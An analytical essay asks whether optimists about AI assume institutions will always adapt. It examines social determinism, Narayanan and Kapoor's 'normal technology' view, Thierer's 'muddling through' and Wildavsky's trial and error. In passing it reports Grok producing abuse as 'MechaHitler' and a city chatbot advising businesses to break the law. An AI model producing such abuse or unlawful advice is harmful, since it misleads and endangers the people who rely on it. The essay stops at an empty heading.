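# Do optimists about AI assume that institutions will always adapt?

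## The charge of social determinism and what it would take to prove it

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and determines how society changes. Social determinism is the reverse view, that social forces determine what a technology does and its own properties matter little. Scholars have debated the two for decades, mostly to reject the first, and the debate now includes AI. Some optimists expect AI's effects to arrive slowly, and expect laws, firms, professions and norms to shape them, as they shaped the effects of electricity and cars. Critics reply that this repeats the technological determinist's mistake in reverse, because it treats society's success in controlling technology as assured.

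Critics more often make the opposite charge, technological determinism. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) complains that American public figures, including Senator Bernie Sanders and former president Joe Biden, speak of AI as a force acting on society from outside, while academic specialists think that society shapes technology. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) extend the complaint to three camps that agree about little else. They read one manifesto-style text each from a group that fears human extinction, a champion of faster development and a group concerned with present-day harms, and concluded that all three present AI's course as predetermined. That conclusion seems strained for the third group, which by their own account thinks that people can reshape AI or refuse it. It is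 easy to accuse an opponent of determinism, but proving the charge requires defining the term first.

### Television and the two determinisms

In *The Technology and the Society*, the cultural critic Raymond Williams (1974) listed nine things people might mean when they say that television has altered our world. Five are versions of technological determinism, in which the invention comes first and causes changes in family life, politics or even perception that would not have happened without it. In the other four, television serves something already present in society or in human nature, such as a demand for centralised entertainment or for a profitable new machine for the home. On this view, if nobody had invented television, something else would have manipulated and entertained people, perhaps less powerfully. Williams called this view "symptomatic technology", and it is a form of social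 determinism.

Williams (1975) thought both views failed because they cut technology off from society. Later in *Television*, he offered a middle position in which determination means "the setting of limits and the exertion of pressures". Britain and the United States had the same technology, but British broadcasters ran a public service in the spirit of the priest and the teacher, while American ones sold airtime to whoever could pay. The technology had therefore not settled what the institutions would be. It did put pressure on them, because anyone could watch without training, and viewers in both systems looked for other sources that the people in charge had not planned for. Williams saw the same pattern in the history of reading. The ruling class of industrial Britain chose to teach workers to read so that they could follow instructions and study the Bible, but could not do so without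 also enabling them to read the radical press.

In *Introductory essay*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) explain that technological determinism combines two claims. The first, which they reject, is that technology changes independently and affects society from outside. The second, which they think is partly true, is that technology causes social change. Their example is the stirrup. The historian Lynn White credited it with creating feudalism, because it let armoured men fight from horseback and societies then had to support such men with land. But the stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest. It did matter, but in combination with conditions that existed in some places and not in others.

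Social determinism divides in the same way, into the claim that social groups decide which technologies appear and in what form, and the claim that society decides what a technology does once it exists. The charge against AI optimists concerns the second. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1986), the political theorist Langdon Winner accepted that looking for social causes is a useful corrective to naive technological determinism, but observed that, taken literally, the idea implies that technical things do not matter at all.

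Few people go that far. Paragas and Lin (2016), in *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, treat technological and social determinism as ends of a continuum. They distinguish "hard" versions of technological determinism, in which technology is all-powerful, from "soft" ones, in which it is one important factor among several. The same distinction applies to social determinism. A person who thinks that institutions matter a great deal is a soft social determinist at most, and so is nearly everyone who works on policy. The charge of social determinism is a serious objection only to a harder version of the view.

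### Why slow diffusion would give institutions time

Much of the optimists' confidence rests on timing. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the usual version of this argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They separate four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Product development, which they call innovation, turns those methods into something people can use, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. Adoption is a person or firm deciding to use the product. Diffusion is the broader social process through which use spreads and deepens. For a disruptive technology, diffusion may require firms to reorganise and legislatures to change the law.

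Progress at one stage is poor evidence of progress at the next. Narayanan, in the slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, gives each stage its own measure: standardised tests for methods, trials of whether professionals work better with a product, surveys of early users, and economic indicators for the final stage. According to the essay, about 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those numbers are old by the standards of the field, but they still show that a technology can reach a large part of the population before it changes much of what people do all day.

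Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI can spread no faster than people and organisations change their habits. Their main precedent is electricity. The economic historian Paul David found that its gains hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines, and then change how they hired, trained and supervised workers. Safety concerns add further delay where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Such failures give hospitals and regulators a reason to wait. If AI spreads over decades, regulators can study its harms while they are small, and courts and professions can work out rules before everyone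 depends on it.

This argument is reasonable but incomplete. David measured benefits, and slow benefits do not imply slow harms. Some harms, such as a serious cyberattack, need only a handful of users and can happen before most of the economy adopts the technology. The argument also assumes that caution delays the release of products, which is sometimes false. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by forecasters who expect much faster change, cites the chatbot Grok. Its owners released an untested update, after which it called itself "MechaHitler" and produced abuse for hours. They took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. Hospitals may stay cautious for decades, but that does not stop a social network from releasing a product carelessly. Even where diffusion is slow, it only gives institutions time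 to adapt, which they may or may not use.

### The argument in premises

An institution, in this debate, is a lasting set of rules and organisations, such as a court, regulator, profession, market or legislature. Institutional adaptation means changes in rules, organisations or norms that bring a technology's harms to a tolerable level. With those definitions, the reasoning that critics attribute to the optimists is short:

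1. Institutions brought the harms of earlier powerful technologies to a tolerable level.
2. AI resembles those technologies in the respects that made this possible.
3. So institutions will bring AI's harms to a tolerable level.

The historical record may be worse than premise 1 assumes. People looking for examples of successful adaptation tend to think of technologies they now live with comfortably. They see a technology that still does great damage as a current problem, so they don't count it as a failure to adapt. People can also mistake resignation for control. If the public stops being shocked by a harm that is as large as ever, the public has adapted in the ordinary sense of the word, but institutions have not reduced the harm.

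Premise 2 can fail even if the record is excellent, because only some resemblances matter. AI may well resemble electricity in having thousands of uses and in requiring firms to reorganise, but control depends on how long people have between the first warning and irreversible damage, whether anyone can identify who is responsible, and whether a government can withdraw the technology once it is in use. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project think the resemblance will break down completely. They expect that within two to ten years AI will enter a loop of improving itself, which electricity could not do, and that it will end up so capable that judgements about what AI cannot do will no longer apply. A person can doubt that forecast and still worry about premise 2, for instance because regulators and courts are starting to rely on the technology they have to control.

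More technical knowledge may not settle which precedents fit AI. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) studied the related dispute over whether human-level AI would transform society at all, and found that the two camps differed mainly in their ideas about history and technological change. The disagreement over precedents looks similar.

To prove social determinism in the strict sense, a critic has to show that an optimist believes the outcome is assured because of what society is like, with AI's own properties making little difference. Showing that the optimist's premise is weak does not prove this. For example, someone who expects slow change because complex models are hard to test is relying on a fact about the technology, so they may be badly mistaken about the speed of AI without being a social determinist.

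### Possible, likely, reliable, inevitable

Much of the quarrel comes from treating four different claims as one.

| Claim | What it asserts about AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation is possible | Institutions have, or could build, the means to bring AI's harms to a tolerable level | A grave harm that no feasible rule or organisation could contain |
| Adaptation is likely | Institutions will probably do so | A record of comparable cases in which they failed at least as often as they succeeded |
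| Adaptation is reliable | We can expect them to do so in time, sufficiently and at a bearable cost | A few grave failures, even among many successes |
| Adaptation is inevitable | They will do so whatever people choose and whatever AI is like | A single failure |

Only the last claim is determinism in the strict sense. Fisher and Severini make a similar distinction among people who predict that AI will transform the world. The "strong" ones, such as the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, called the transformation inevitable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a "weak" one, called it likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. An optimist about institutions can weaken the claim in the same way by saying what adaptation depends on, perhaps a competent regulator or enough warning. Other people can then check whether those conditions hold.

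Institutions can be likely to control each hazard without being reliable across many. Suppose, for illustration, that they have a 90% chance of bringing any one serious hazard under control. If AI poses ten such hazards and the outcomes are independent, the chance of success with all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. Whether that is good enough depends on the consequences of failure. A society can recover from many kinds of failure and try again, but if failure on one of the ten would be irreversible, a 90% chance of success is too low to rely on.

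A mistaken belief that institutions adapt reliably can do as much damage to policy as a belief that they adapt inevitably. A minister who holds either belief has little reason to pay for inspectors, emergency plans or new legal powers before a harm appears, while one who thinks adaptation is possible or likely, but uncertain, has good reason to pay for all of them. So a critic who fails to prove that optimists are strict determinists may still have found a serious mistake in their thinking.

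Confidence in adaptation can also turn into the older technological determinism, because a person can believe both that nobody can steer technology and that society will cope with it. MacKenzie and Wajcman criticize technological determinism for leading people to ask how to adapt to a technology when they could ask how to shape it. An optimist who takes AI's development as given and counts on society to adjust afterwards is thinking in the same way. Dotson (2015) applies the criticism of technological determinism to the rhetoric of "permissionless innovation", the idea that inventors should be free to release new technology without asking first.

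### How to judge a past case

Claims that institutions adapt reliably need a standard for success. Without one, any hazard that has since faded will look like evidence of successful adaptation. The test for each case is whether adaptation came in time, was sufficient, and imposed bearable burdens.

Adaptation comes in time if it arrives before most of the damage it could have prevented. The delay can be measured from the first use of a technology, the first good evidence of harm, or the point when experts broadly agreed about the harm, and this choice can change the result by decades. Adaptation is sufficient only if it reduces the harm. Passing a law is not enough if nobody enforces it, and a fall in deaths is weak evidence that the law worked if some unrelated change would have produced the same fall. The losses to count include what people suffered while institutions adapted, and any money,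 freedom or useful technology lost because of the remedy. Who bore them also matters, since losses that look small across a whole country may have fallen almost entirely on one town or one trade.

These tests can give different answers about the same case. If a government bans a poison after fifty years and the poison disappears, the adaptation was sufficient but late, and the people harmed in the meantime may have suffered more than anyone would call bearable. This is easy to miss in hindsight because the eventual outcome is more visible than the earlier harm. A quick ban on something mostly harmless can also arrive in time and work, but do more harm than it prevents.

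The sociologist William Ogburn held that institutions adapt to material change, but late, and he called the delay "cultural lag". Winner holds that some technologies limit what a society can do with them, whatever its institutions intend. Social constructivists explain a technology's form and success by how groups interpret it and negotiate over it. Strong optimists believe that societies reliably adapt to new technology and that we should expect the same with AI. Their critics answer that this treats a choice as a forecast. Conditional optimists say that institutions can adapt to AI if people do the necessary work. Narayanan and Kapoor place themselves in this group when they call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction" in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

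## The view that institutions can shape AI if people act

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society a great deal, and they compare it to electricity and the internet. They warn that it may bring mass surveillance, greater inequality and heavy job losses in some occupations, but they are optimistic that people can control it. Their central claim in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* is that a long chain of events separates an improvement in AI from its effects on society, and that both benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it. Firms, professions and legislatures can therefore step in at many points. They think this would remain true even if AI learned to improve its own design, because many of the limits on it are external. For example, a brilliant AI chemist would still have to wait for the results of drug trials.

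### What slows AI at each stage

Researchers can slow the development of new methods because they tend to crowd around popular ideas. For decades they neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI. Narayanan and Kapoor put little weight on this limit. They write in their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay that their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, so the rapid progress of AI models since then does not refute it.

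Products take longer because they have to work reliably. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through a feedback loop, since better driving lets developers collect better data, but the process took over two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. Much of what office workers know isn't written down, so developers may have to repeat the learning process in each industry or even each firm.

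Then people have to learn to use the products. Almost a year after OpenAI first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. Changes to organisations and laws can take even longer, and Narayanan's slides list both as limits on the final stage. Factory owners learned to rebuild their plants around electricity only through experiments across many industries.

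Institutions themselves impose some of these limits. AI spreads slowly in medicine partly because the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator, supervises medical devices. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as evidence that high-stakes uses will continue to spread slowly. But a government can relax such rules, and AI would then spread faster just as oversight weakened. Slow diffusion gives institutions time to act, but in fields like medicine it also depends on institutions having already acted.

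### Forecasts, conditions and prescriptions

Narayanan and Kapoor mix predictions, the conditions those predictions depend on, and recommendations, sometimes within one sentence. For example, they write that societies "probably will not (and should not)" let AI developers experiment rapidly on people and organisations. The main statements in the 2025 essay and the guide can be sorted as follows.

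| Statement | Kind | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| "we can and must regulate them" (of new high-stakes uses of AI) | Prescription | Regulators with the power and the will to act |
| The view is "as much a prescription as a prediction" | Both | People acting on the advice |
| "progress is not automatic" | Condition | Policies that help AI's benefits to spread |
| Safety races end once regulation makes firms bear the costs | Forecast | Someone passing and enforcing the regulation |
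| The dangers of autonomous AI will act as a "natural check" on giving up control | Forecast | Those who give up control suffering from the errors |
| Market forces will be the main reason that people keep control | Forecast | Buyers noticing and rejecting error-prone AI |
| "slow diffusion will continue to be the norm in high-consequence tasks" | Forecast | Regulators and professions keeping their safety rules |

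Narayanan and Kapoor regard regulation as a choice, as the word "must" shows in "we can and must regulate them". Their example is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices that automated trading may have helped cause. It led to new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. This shows that regulators can respond to a new danger from automation, but not that they usually do.

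Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast about safety races does not explain what makes a government pass safety rules. Companies compete to cut corners when someone else pays for the accidents, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite industries from steamboats to aviation in which this happened before regulation. The omission matters for their discussion of self-driving cars, which compares four companies and finds that safety and market success went together: Waymo leads, while Cruise was due to close and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They describe the role of regulation as "small but helpful". Yet they also write that losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind, and only a regulator could take the licence away, so the comparison is weak evidence that markets reward safety on their own.

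The "natural check" has a similar weakness. The idea is that people who give an AI system too much control will suffer from its errors and then reduce that control. This works for a firm whose own accounts the system ruins, but it works badly when the errors hurt customers or strangers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say past safety races happened because companies could pass the costs of accidents on to others.

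They come closest to strong optimism when they discuss the fear that a powerful AI would follow a command too literally, with disastrous results. They reply that such a system would fail at minor jobs long before anyone gave it an important one, and they call this "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology". If they were right, organisations would avoid the danger almost by habit. But organisations only often, not always, test a system before they trust it. Later, the essay mentions a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law, evidently because the city had not tested it enough.

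### Resilience and nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor's main policy proposal is resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. It requires work before the harm occurs, to limit the damage. For example, criminals send phishing emails to trick people into giving away passwords. A request to an AI model for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, so Narayanan and Kapoor would improve email filters and browsers and train staff to recognise phishing. Against biological weapons, they would have suppliers screen orders for synthetic biology materials more carefully. These defences help whether or not the attacker used AI.

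Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nonproliferation, which means limiting the number of people, firms or states that have powerful AI. Examples are export controls on chips, licences for developers and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They think such policies are brittle. If a thief steals a restricted model, or a rival learns to build one cheaply, a society that relied on the restriction has little other protection. Restrictions also leave more products dependent on the same few models, so one flaw can affect all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

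Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience has risks of its own. Some measures would help whatever AI turns out to be, such as early warning systems, reports of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Others could do harm if the normal technology view is wrong. Releasing open-weight models spreads power and helps defenders, but it could also make a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course. That may be difficult, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

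### Weak government as an obstacle

In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor defended resilience in another Knight Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* The journalist Derek Thompson had agreed with them about jobs in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), but he thought AI dangerous enough to justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government.

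They argue that such measures take a great deal of effort and would not work for long. Nuclear nonproliferation required a treaty, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation, and governments could enforce it to some degree because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and rivals can match the leading models within months. They also point out that the US government once restricted encryption software for fear that criminals would use it. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

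Narayanan and Kapoor also qualify their case by conceding that slow diffusion does not delay misuse, since an attacker has no need to reorganise a firm or retrain its staff. The harm from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. They point out that tools for finding software flaws, which anyone could download, have outperformed people for years and became core tools for defenders. But during the transition, internet worms did billions of dollars of damage and fifteen-year-olds brought down major websites. Defences improved too late to prevent much of this harm.

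Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that "we are not great at normal policymaking". Resilience requires a legislature to provide money, agencies to work together, and someone to warn hospitals, schools and power companies about new threats. They think the United States has lost much of its ability to do such things because decades of new procedures and veto points (stages at which someone can block a decision) have weakened the state. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

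This is gloomier than Narayanan's World Bank slides, where his answer on preparedness for catastrophic risks was "We have work to do but we're on track". The change is only partial, since the 2025 essay already noted the complaint that governments spend too little on problems such as pandemic prevention. But weak government was a side remark there, and it is now central to the argument.

It also weakens their comparison of the two policies. A president can impose some restrictions on AI companies alone, while resilience needs many bodies to cooperate, including a federal government that Narayanan and Kapoor consider bad at this kind of work. If nonproliferation gains only a few months, an unfunded resilience programme may gain even less. A fair comparison would judge both policies as a real government would carry them out. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better policymaking is worth the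 effort because societies will need it for later technologies too. That is a good reason to try, but it doesn't make success more likely.

### Can AI beat trained human forecasters?

Their confidence in human control also depends on a claim about AI's abilities. In the 2025 essay they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think chance plays such a large part in these events that good human forecasters are already nearly as accurate as possible. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI has no great advantage over people who use AI, they argue, it will be much easier to control.

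In 2026, forecasting tournaments gave reason to doubt the first of these predictions. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a Cup open to people and machines. Robert de Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August a bot was first, a human was second, and AI held five of the top ten places. In November, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) cited the Cup in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* as evidence that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions.

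The prediction is mainly about teams, however, and Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compared teams directly. Ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Four of the professionals also beat every individual bot. But the professionals' lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, and it had fallen to 1.25 by the spring of 2026, when Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported similar evidence from another test, which compared AI models with people who have exceptional records in forecasting contests.

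The prediction has held so far, though the human teams' lead over the bots has almost gone. The bots should level off at about a tie if human teams are close to the limit, and will probably pull ahead if they are not. The change from spring to summer was too small to show which is happening. Narayanan and Kapoor note in the guide that advances in AI may improve the human teams as well as the bots, because people can use AI too. This makes the prediction harder to refute, since a human team that copied the best bots would match them.

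Even a lasting tie between human and AI forecasters would be weak evidence that people will stay in control. Alexander points out that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An organisation that can get an equally good forecast from a machine has a reason to stop asking people. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar danger when a person has to approve every AI decision, in which the person either approves decisions without scrutiny or loses out to a less safe competitor. There is still some room for human judgement in conditional forecasts, which Alexander lists as an open challenge for AI. These forecasts estimate, for example, how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Governments need answers to questions like that when they choose between policies.

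### Whether institutions will do the work

Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that institutions will inevitably control AI. They present their forecasts as the median outcome, and in the guide they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI comes to improve itself. They think people's habits change slowly but predictably, while institutional reform is "much more uncertain". Their example is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They also give weight to AI's own properties, relying on its unreliability and on the limits of prediction. They are therefore not social determinists in the strict sense.

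Their forecasts still depend on institutions acting. Firms will pay for the accidents they cause only if courts or regulators make them, and AI will keep spreading slowly in high-stakes uses only if someone keeps enforcing safety rules. Narayanan and Kapoor offer some evidence that this will happen. Aviation regulators have held AI to existing safety standards, and American states passed dozens of AI laws in 2024. But their most detailed account of a government, in the May 2026 essay, describes one that has not acted even where experts agree. The essays make a good case that institutions can adapt, but they do not show that institutions are likely to, let alone that they will do so reliably.

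Narayanan and Kapoor reject numerical estimates of AI risk partly because no set of past events is similar enough to AI to provide a base rate. If that is right, we cannot learn much from past industries about how likely governments are to control AI's gravest risks. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that technologies spread in more regular ways than disasters occur. That would support their forecast of slow diffusion, but we still would not know whether a legislature will use the extra time.

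The legal scholar Paul Ohm, who reviewed Narayanan and Kapoor's work for Jotwell in June 2026, agrees with most of it. He thinks the burden of proof should fall on people who believe that AI is unlike any earlier technology. But AI could resemble earlier technologies and still do lasting damage, so assigning the burden this way does not settle whether institutions will cope. Ohm objects that Narayanan and Kapoor rely too much on resilience and pay too little attention to concentrated power. A small number of investors and companies profit from AI, and he expects their influence to make it hard to prevent uses that increase their revenue and control. If he is right, some of the people best placed to intervene have a financial reason not to.

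## The view that societies reliably cope with new technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism depends on work that institutions may not do. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, is more confident. He contributed a short statement to *Closing Thoughts*, a collection of essays by Michael Zimmer, Ari Wallach and colleagues that Elon University published in 2026. He wrote that humans have repeatedly overcome the challenges of new technology, and he expects AI to "prove, once again" that they can, because they possess "remarkable coping capabilities". This is strong optimism because he bases his expectation about AI on past success.

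Few other people state the view so plainly. Mícheál Ó Foghlú, an engineering director at Google, comes close in *The Ultimate Team-Up*, a companion collection by John Smart, David Vivancos and colleagues. He thinks AI may well disrupt more than computers, smartphones and data networks did, but he infers from humanity's long history of adaptation that a bet on human flexibility "seems safe". The historian Ada Palmer can sound similar when she writes that people have feared fake news for twenty generations and "always learned to arm ourselves" against it. But her optimism about AI, "If we try, we can", is conditional.

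Thierer and Ó Foghlú were both answering a survey of 386 experts, reported in Anderson and Rainie's *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (2026). The experts were not a random sample. About half expected people to be somewhat or very resilient as AI's role grows, and 45% expected them to be only a little resilient or not resilient at all.

### Muddling through

Thierer gave a fuller account of his view in *Muddling Through* (2014). He borrowed the phrase from the science writer Joel Garreau, who described three stories that people tell about technology. In "Heaven", technology makes almost everything better, and in "Hell", it threatens humanity with extinction. In "Prevail", which Thierer prefers, people muddle through and adapt technology to their own purposes.

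Thierer's main example is photography. In the late nineteenth century, strangers could for the first time take a person's picture without permission. The lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis complained in 1890 that photographers and newspapers had invaded private life. Thierer argues that attitudes changed quickly and that people developed an etiquette against intrusive photography. But he also calls Warren and Brandeis's essay the most important ever written on privacy law. The two critics therefore helped bring about the adjustment, and privacy law might have developed more slowly if everyone had dismissed their alarm as panic.

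Thierer's writing and related work on risk suggest a rough sequence in how people cope with new technology, though he doesn't give a complete list. Users learn first, by finding out what a product does badly and changing their habits. Thierer thinks they can seldom learn this in advance, because nobody can map the unknown. Norms form as people decide what they will tolerate from one another. Google Glass, glasses with a built-in camera, became so stigmatized that people called its wearers "Glassholes". Firms respond to protect their reputations, and Thierer cites companies that reversed decisions after customers shamed them on Twitter.

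If a product injures someone, a court can make the manufacturer pay, which gives other manufacturers a reason to take care. Thierer accepts that solutions to the hardest problems sometimes include legal remedies. Firms that might have to pay damages will want insurance, and insurers can charge riskier firms more. Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, suggests in *The Ultimate Team-Up* that new AI tools may create a need for such insurance. Legislatures act last, once experience has shown which problems remain.

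These six defences all depend on users, customers, courts, insurers and legislators knowing that a harm has happened and which product caused it. If a chemical causes cancer after thirty years, users learn nothing in the meantime, the manufacturer keeps its good name, victims struggle to prove their case, and insurers have no claims to base prices on. The defences are therefore likely to fail together, and adding more of them gives less protection than it seems to.

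### Why Thierer wants legislatures to wait

Thierer recommends this order as well as describing it. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he defends permissionless innovation as the default for AI. He contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which generally holds a technology back until a regulator approves it. He argues that precaution deprives society of new products, jobs and growth, and prevents people from learning by experiment.

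He allows exceptions, such as pervasive automated policing with facial recognition. For global risks he recommends "soft law", meaning informal rules and norms, and constant communication among governments, developers and professional bodies. This takes more deliberate effort than the phrase "muddling through" suggests.

Thierer also calls bans and pauses on AI futile, because many nations would never agree to them. *Muddling Through* claims more broadly that some social adaptation is inevitable and that law can only slightly slow it. This comes close to technological determinism. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who also answered Anderson and Rainie's survey, objects to talk of an imperative to adapt for much the same reason as MacKenzie and Wajcman. Thierer is inconsistent here, since he also insists that individuals and institutions actively shape their tools.

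### Wildavsky on trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a more careful case for learning from mistakes in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. He compared anticipation, in which a central authority tries to predict and prevent dangers, with resilience, which means coping with unexpected dangers after they appear and learning from them. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay that quotes the book at length, gives his examples from medicine. Forbidding a drug until its maker proves it safe is anticipation, while an industry that can quickly develop drugs for new diseases provides resilience.

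Wildavsky argues that people can imagine many more dangers than will turn out to be real, and that they cannot tell in advance which ones will. Suppose officials suspect 100 hazards, five of which are real, and have enough money to prevent 20. If they choose at random, they will on average prevent one real hazard and have nothing left for the other four. The same money spent on hospitals and emergency services might help with all five. But if officials can identify the real hazards, they can prevent all five and have money to spare. Wildavsky's conclusion therefore depends on how poorly officials can identify the real hazards in advance.

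Wildavsky also argued that prevention creates its own risks. Contemporary Thinkers' *Aaron Wildavsky* gives the example of banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use. Manufacturers may replace it with one that is less well understood, which may leave people less safe. A piece published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) applies this idea to AI, arguing that debates about AI safety should make central Wildavsky's principle that safety and danger coexist in the same objects and practices.

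Wealth is another part of the argument, because a rich society has more to spare when something goes wrong. Wildavsky compared a 1971 earthquake in Los Angeles, which killed few people, with a slightly weaker one the following year in Managua, Nicaragua, which killed thousands. But the comparison doesn't clearly favour resilience, because Los Angeles also had earthquake building codes, which are a form of anticipation. In his 1988 review of *Searching for Safety*, Martin Katzman of Oak Ridge National Laboratory agreed that richer societies are safer on average but doubted that each increase in wealth brings more safety. Utah, for instance, was poorer than Nevada but had a much higher life expectancy.

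Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better strategy, but he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Wildavsky and Weiner had already argued in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978) that when people trust their institutions so little, or live in such precarious surroundings, that the slightest error could spread into a catastrophe, they need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover.

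Trial and error also requires errors small enough to learn from and institutions able to learn. *Carrying the Fire* points out that Wildavsky assumed a functioning society in which markets transmit information and institutions accumulate lessons. A strong optimist can't use his theory to show that institutions will work, because the theory assumes that they already do.

Katzman's review offers a rule for choosing between the strategies. Anticipation suits familiar technologies whose accidents are not catastrophic. Problems with unfamiliar technologies are difficult or impossible to predict, so a general capacity to respond may be a better use of resources. The rule gives little help with a technology that is both unfamiliar and possibly catastrophic, which is how the most worried critics see AI.

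Katzman also thought Wildavsky was too hostile to the tort system, which lets injured people sue for damages. Katzman saw it as a major source of resilience because it can spread the cost of an accident beyond the victims. But he observed that spreading losses, as insurance also does, lets people as a whole take more risks. Compensation can therefore make a technology more acceptable without making it safer.

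### The argument from false alarms

Thierer's other main argument is that critics predicted earlier technologies would ruin privacy, morals or employment, and those predictions mostly failed, so we should expect the same of predictions about AI. He attributes the past panics to nostalgia, sensational journalism, groups that profit from fear, and people's tendency to worry about what new media will do to others. These are good reasons to check an alarm before acting on it but poor reasons to dismiss it, because nostalgic people and sensational newspapers would also raise the alarm about a technology that really was dangerous.

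In *Don't Panic*, Higgins (2026) applies the induction to jobs. A century and a half ago, most people worked on farms. New techniques removed most of the need for their labour without causing widespread unemployment, and Higgins concludes that fears of such unemployment are "usually misplaced". This claim is narrower than Thierer's. The example also suits a slow technology better than a fast one, because farm workers had generations to move into other work.

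A prediction of harm can fail because the danger never existed, or because it did and people dealt with it. Only the second kind is evidence that societies cope. In *Again, We Humans Are Pretty Good at Adapting to Technological Change* (2015), Thierer welcomed research by the sociologist Keith Hampton, which suggested that digital technology can add to people's relationships, much as the telephone did. But if the telephone never threatened friendship, the fact that friendship survived shows only that the critics were wrong about telephones. A list of failed predictions that mixes the two kinds will make societies look better at coping than they are.

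Thierer also quotes Garreau's remark that people have long predicted the end of the world and none of the predictions has come true. However, if one had come true, nobody would be alive to record it. Even for lesser dangers, such as those in studies of environmental false alarms, the proportion of warnings that prove false depends on which cases the researcher includes.

### What would count as failure

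"Societies cope" could mean merely that they survive. That has been true of most technologies, but it is a very low standard, since a country can survive a product that kills thousands of its people every year. It could also mean that societies adjust eventually. Without a deadline, no case can refute this, because people may still solve any problem that remains. Thierer's 2026 statement has this difficulty because he describes an endless cycle in which people build tools, the tools create problems, and people build more tools to solve them. Even a harm that has lasted fifty years can then count as a problem people haven't solved yet.

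A more useful claim is that societies adjust with tolerable harm. Thierer needs something like this to justify making legislatures wait, but he has trouble defending it. The technology critic Michael Sacasas objected that a change isn't necessarily benign just because people get used to it. Thierer called this "undoubtedly true", but doubted that the two of them could agree on a standard for judging, and suggested a truce based on the phrase "something gained, something lost". In *A Short Response to Michael Sacasas on Advice for Tech Writers* (2014), he added that much study was still needed on whether muddling through leaves us better off.

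Yet he ends *Muddling Through* by predicting that we will "come out better", and asks for faith in humanity's ability to adjust to the future "no matter what it throws at us". The 2016 edition of his book *Permissionless Innovation* is just as sweeping: "We prevailed and prospered" (reprinted in *Quotation of the Day*, 2016). He supports this optimism by pointing out that people live longer, healthier and more comfortable lives. That is good evidence that technology as a whole has been worth having, but not that societies controlled each serious hazard without unreasonable losses.

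Wildavsky faced a similar question after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Trial Without Error* (1979), his letter to *American Scientist*, discusses whether the accident refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". He thought it did not, because accidents suggest that risk is part of life. This is a fair reply about one accident, but if every accident confirms that risk is part of life, no number of accidents can count against the thesis. An optimist can avoid this problem by setting a limit in advance, such as a number of deaths or a number of years between good evidence of harm and an effective response.

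### The burden of proof

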